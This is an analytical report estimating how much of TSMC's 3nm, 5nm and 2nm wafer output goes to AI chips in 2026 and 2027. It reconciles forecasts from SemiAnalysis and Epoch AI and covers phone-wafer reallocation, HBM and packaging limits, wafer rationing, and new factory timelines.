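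The forecast also depends on how many N3 wafers TSMC makes, and estimates of that number rose soon afterward. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026) reports that supply-chain sources had expected TSMC's Taiwanese factories to reach 150,000 N3 wafers a month by the end of 2026, but by April they expected 180,000. If SemiAnalysis had assumed steady growth from 125,000 to 150,000, its total for the year would have been about 1.65 million wafers. Later reports imply about 1.9 million. AI's share would be 64% if AI customers received all the extra wafers and 51% if they received none. The higher figure is more likely, because TSMC said in April that it was expanding N3 to meet AI demand.

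TSMC's revenue is consistent with a share of this size. If wafers still bring in about 87% of its revenue, as in 2025, N3 revenue rose from $6.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $13.4 billion a year later. Smartphone revenue was flat. If AI accounted for all of the growth and none of the earlier revenue, it made up 51% of N3 revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The true figure is higher if phone chips moved from N3 to N2, and lower if some of the growth came from PC processors, ordinary server processors or phone chips that moved from N5 to N3.

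### From 10% to 60%

Epoch AI's 10% for 2025 and SemiAnalysis's 60% for 2026 are compatible because they cover different years, nodes and chips. Estimating AI's 2026 share of N3 and N5 together shows how much each difference contributes to the gap. The estimate is this report's own and uses the following assumptions for TSMC.

| Quantity in 2026 | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers | 1.9 million | 130,000 a month for three months, then 160,000–175,000 for nine |
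| AI-related share of N3 | 59% | SemiAnalysis's "just under 60%" |
| N5 wafers | 2.2 million | TSMC's 90% share of Epoch AI's world total for 2025 |
| AI-related wafers on N5 | 350,000 | 4 million Blackwells at 15 per wafer, plus 80,000 wafers for other AI chips |
| Host CPUs and networking | 15% of AI-related wafers | A guess |

TrendForce's monthly N3 figures are for capacity, which can exceed output, but the difference should be small in 2026. EMSNow's *Strong AI Momentum to Drive 24.8% Growth in Foundry Revenue in 2026* reports that TrendForce expected TSMC's lines at 5/4 nm and below to stay fully used through the end of the year.

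On these assumptions, AI-related chips use about 1.12 million N3 wafers and 350,000 N5 wafers, or 36% of the combined 4.1 million. The next table changes one part of Epoch AI's definition at a time until it matches SemiAnalysis's.

| What the figure counts | AI share |
|---|---|
| 2025, accelerators, N3 and N5, worldwide | 10% |
| 2026, accelerators, N3 and N5, worldwide | 27% |
| The same, TSMC only | 30% |
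| The same, plus host CPUs and networking | 36% |
| The same, N3 only | 59% |

About a third of the gap comes from growth between 2025 and 2026, and nearly half comes from leaving N5 out. Even so, accelerators would use about 1.25 million wafers in 2026, over three times Epoch AI's count for 2025. Some of that rise may come from differences between the two firms' methods, since Epoch AI's 2025 count is probably too low.

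The N5 assumptions are the weakest. TSMC's N5 revenue stayed at $11.2 to 11.5 billion in each of the first three quarters of 2026. At prices 5% above Epoch AI's estimate, that would mean about 620,000 wafers a quarter, or 2.5 million a year. But TSMC is converting N5 equipment to N3, which could reduce N5 output to 2.0 million. Combining these totals with 250,000 to 450,000 AI wafers on N5 and the full range of N3 capacity gives an AI share of 31 to 41%. If SemiAnalysis is wrong and AI takes only half of N3, the central estimate falls to 32%.

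Counting N2 would also lower the 2026 share, to about 32% if 500,000 N2 wafers were produced and none were for AI.

### What phone wafers could add

AI companies could get more N3 wafers in 2026 if phone makers bought fewer. When Chiam and colleagues wrote, phone makers had placed orders that assumed low single-digit growth in unit sales. But rising memory prices were making phones more expensive, and SemiAnalysis already saw signs that the industry would have to plan for a low double-digit decline instead. The table shows how many accelerators TSMC could make from the released wafers if it made only Rubins or only TPU v7s.

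| Share of the 437,000 phone wafers moved | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | 0.1 million | 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 109,000 | 0.7 million | 1.5 million |

An extra 0.7 million Rubins would equal about 12% of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 0.7 million Rubins from 109,000 wafers works out to 6.4 per wafer, less than half the 14.9 B200s per wafer calculated from Epoch AI's yields, although the dies are about the same size. SemiAnalysis may have assumed lower yields on N3P, or included wafers for the CPUs and networking chips that accompany each GPU. At 14.9 per wafer, those wafers would make 1.6 million Rubins.

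These accelerators would also need HBM. According to Chiam and colleagues, a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand. But HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, and the new HBM4 generation needs nearly four times as much, so the freed capacity could add HBM equal to only 20 to 27% of demand. SemiAnalysis's main forecast is that shipments will fall by only 10 to 15%. A 10% fall would free enough capacity for 8 to 11% more HBM.

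Memory makers might not make that switch. Ordinary memory had become about as profitable as HBM, or more so, and SemiAnalysis believed producers had already planned for a 10 to 15% fall in consumer shipments.

Packaging also limits supply, and this limit seems to have tightened since the forecast. In March, Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as tight but easing. On TSMC's July call, Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed competing methods such as Intel's EMIB because they would let customers package more of the wafers they buy from TSMC. Without more packaging capacity from TSMC or its competitors, AI dies made on wafers moved from phones would have to wait in storage.

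### Who gets the wafers

Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" and expect it to give AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. They point out that accelerators bring in more money per chip because they have large dies and complex packaging, and that AI provides most of TSMC's growth, while phones and PCs are mature markets. The AI labs' computing commitments also give TSMC several years' notice of demand.

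TSMC rejects the idea that it favors anyone. Wei said in April that "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers."

TSMC has to ration wafers because it does not raise prices enough to bring demand down to supply. In July, Wei joked that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but said his customers could not survive such an increase. Reported increases are far smaller. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, put the rise in wafer prices at over 5%, and TechNode reported in June that TSMC planned to raise N3 prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year.

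Wei says TSMC rations supply partly by balancing it between CPUs and AI processors and by discounting customers' forecasts, which he considers too high in total. He says the company also checks the progress of data centers so that its chips will not sit in inventory.

TSMC could give AI customers most of its new capacity without taking existing wafers from anyone, which would fit both accounts. But the forecast for 2027 implies that non-AI customers would get fewer N3 wafers than they did in 2025. TSMC shipped about 1.19 million that year, by SemiAnalysis's count. Most accelerators still used N5, so non-AI customers probably received about a million. They would receive about 780,000 in 2026 if AI takes 59% of 1.9 million. If output averages 190,000 a month in 2027, a 14% share would give them about 320,000.

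Phone makers may give up many of these wafers voluntarily as they move to N2. But Chiam and colleagues expect some to lose out, because TSMC is unlikely to meet all the remaining demand for N3 phone and PC chips. Customers short of wafers would have to sell older products for longer or move to N2 early. The clearest evidence of favoritism would be TSMC refusing N3 wafers to a phone maker while increasing an AI customer's supply. Smartphone revenue cannot show this, because it combines all nodes and reflects weak demand as well as limited supply.

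### New factories and the move to N2

If AI used 86% of N3 output, taking the remaining 14% from other customers would give it only 16% more wafers. Any growth on N3 beyond that would have to come from new capacity.

TSMC cannot add that capacity quickly because its cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that hold the equipment, are full. Chiam and colleagues expected this to keep N3 supply below demand for the next two years. In the meantime, TSMC is increasing output from its existing lines by raising productivity and moving some production steps to other factories. SemiAnalysis expects N3 to run at over 100% of its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026.

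Wei said in April that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. TSMC does not normally expand a node that has reached its planned capacity, but it has made an exception for N3. The dates below come from 张's report of the October earnings call.

| New N3 factory | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
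| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

Factories take time to reach full output, so those opening in 2027 will add much more supply in 2028 and 2029 than in their first year. Converting N5 equipment to N3 is faster, but it reduces N5 output, so it can raise the number of AI wafers on N3 without increasing the total supply of leading-edge wafers.

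N2 will probably add more wafers in 2027 than the new N3 factories will. Wccftech's *TSMC 3nm & 2nm Wafer Output To Be Boosted By 20%* puts expected N2 capacity at 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and Wei said in October that annual N2 capacity would more than double in 2027. If output averages 100,000 wafers a month in 2027, N2 will supply 1.2 million that year, over 600,000 more than in 2026. That increase is larger than the 460,000 N3 wafers that non-AI customers would lose under SemiAnalysis's forecast, although AI customers will also take some of the N2 wafers.

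AI's share for 2027 is much lower than 86% when N2, N3 and N5 are all counted. Suppose TSMC makes 2.28 million N3 wafers, 2.0 million N5 wafers and 1.2 million N2 wafers, and AI uses 86% of the N3 wafers and 200,000 of the N5 wafers. AI would then use 50% of N3 and N5 wafers combined. Its share of all three nodes would be 39% if it used no N2 wafers, or 45% if it used a quarter of them.

Capacity forecasts have missed in both directions, so these figures are rough. A report that Wccftech attributed to Taiwan's Commercial Times projected 160,000 N3 wafers a month by the end of 2025, but TrendForce later put the actual level at 120,000 to 130,000. An early forecast for the end of 2026 was 150,000 a month, which TSMC had reportedly passed by the second quarter. TSMC's own N2 forecast also proved too low. At its 2026 technology symposium, TSMC projected that N2 capacity would grow by about 70%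 a year from 2026 to 2028. Wei said in July that the figure was now higher, and the October forecast for 2027 alone exceeds 100%.

More supply may not end the shortage. Wei said in July that he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he was not sure whether it would dip before then. In October he said customers were still raising their orders as TSMC expanded, so he could not tell whether the shortage would grow or shrink (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

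AI's share will also vary by node, because phone makers have usually adopted each new node first and accelerators have followed about one generation later. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Apple used nearly all of N3 early on. They forecast that Apple will use only 48% of the next generation, N2, which would be the first time in a decade that it has not dominated a new node. Not all of the other 52% will go to AI, because other phone and PC chip designers also use N2.

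The 48% also combines N2 with A16, a later variant that delivers power through the back of the chip. TSMC designed A16 mainly for high-performance computing, and SemiAnalysis expects that phones won't use it. TSMC is designing the next node, A14, for both phones and high-performance computing, and plans volume production in 2028. Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple's share to recover to 67% at A14. AI could therefore have a smaller share of TSMC's newest node in 2028 than in 2027, even if its share of all leading-edge wafers keeps rising.
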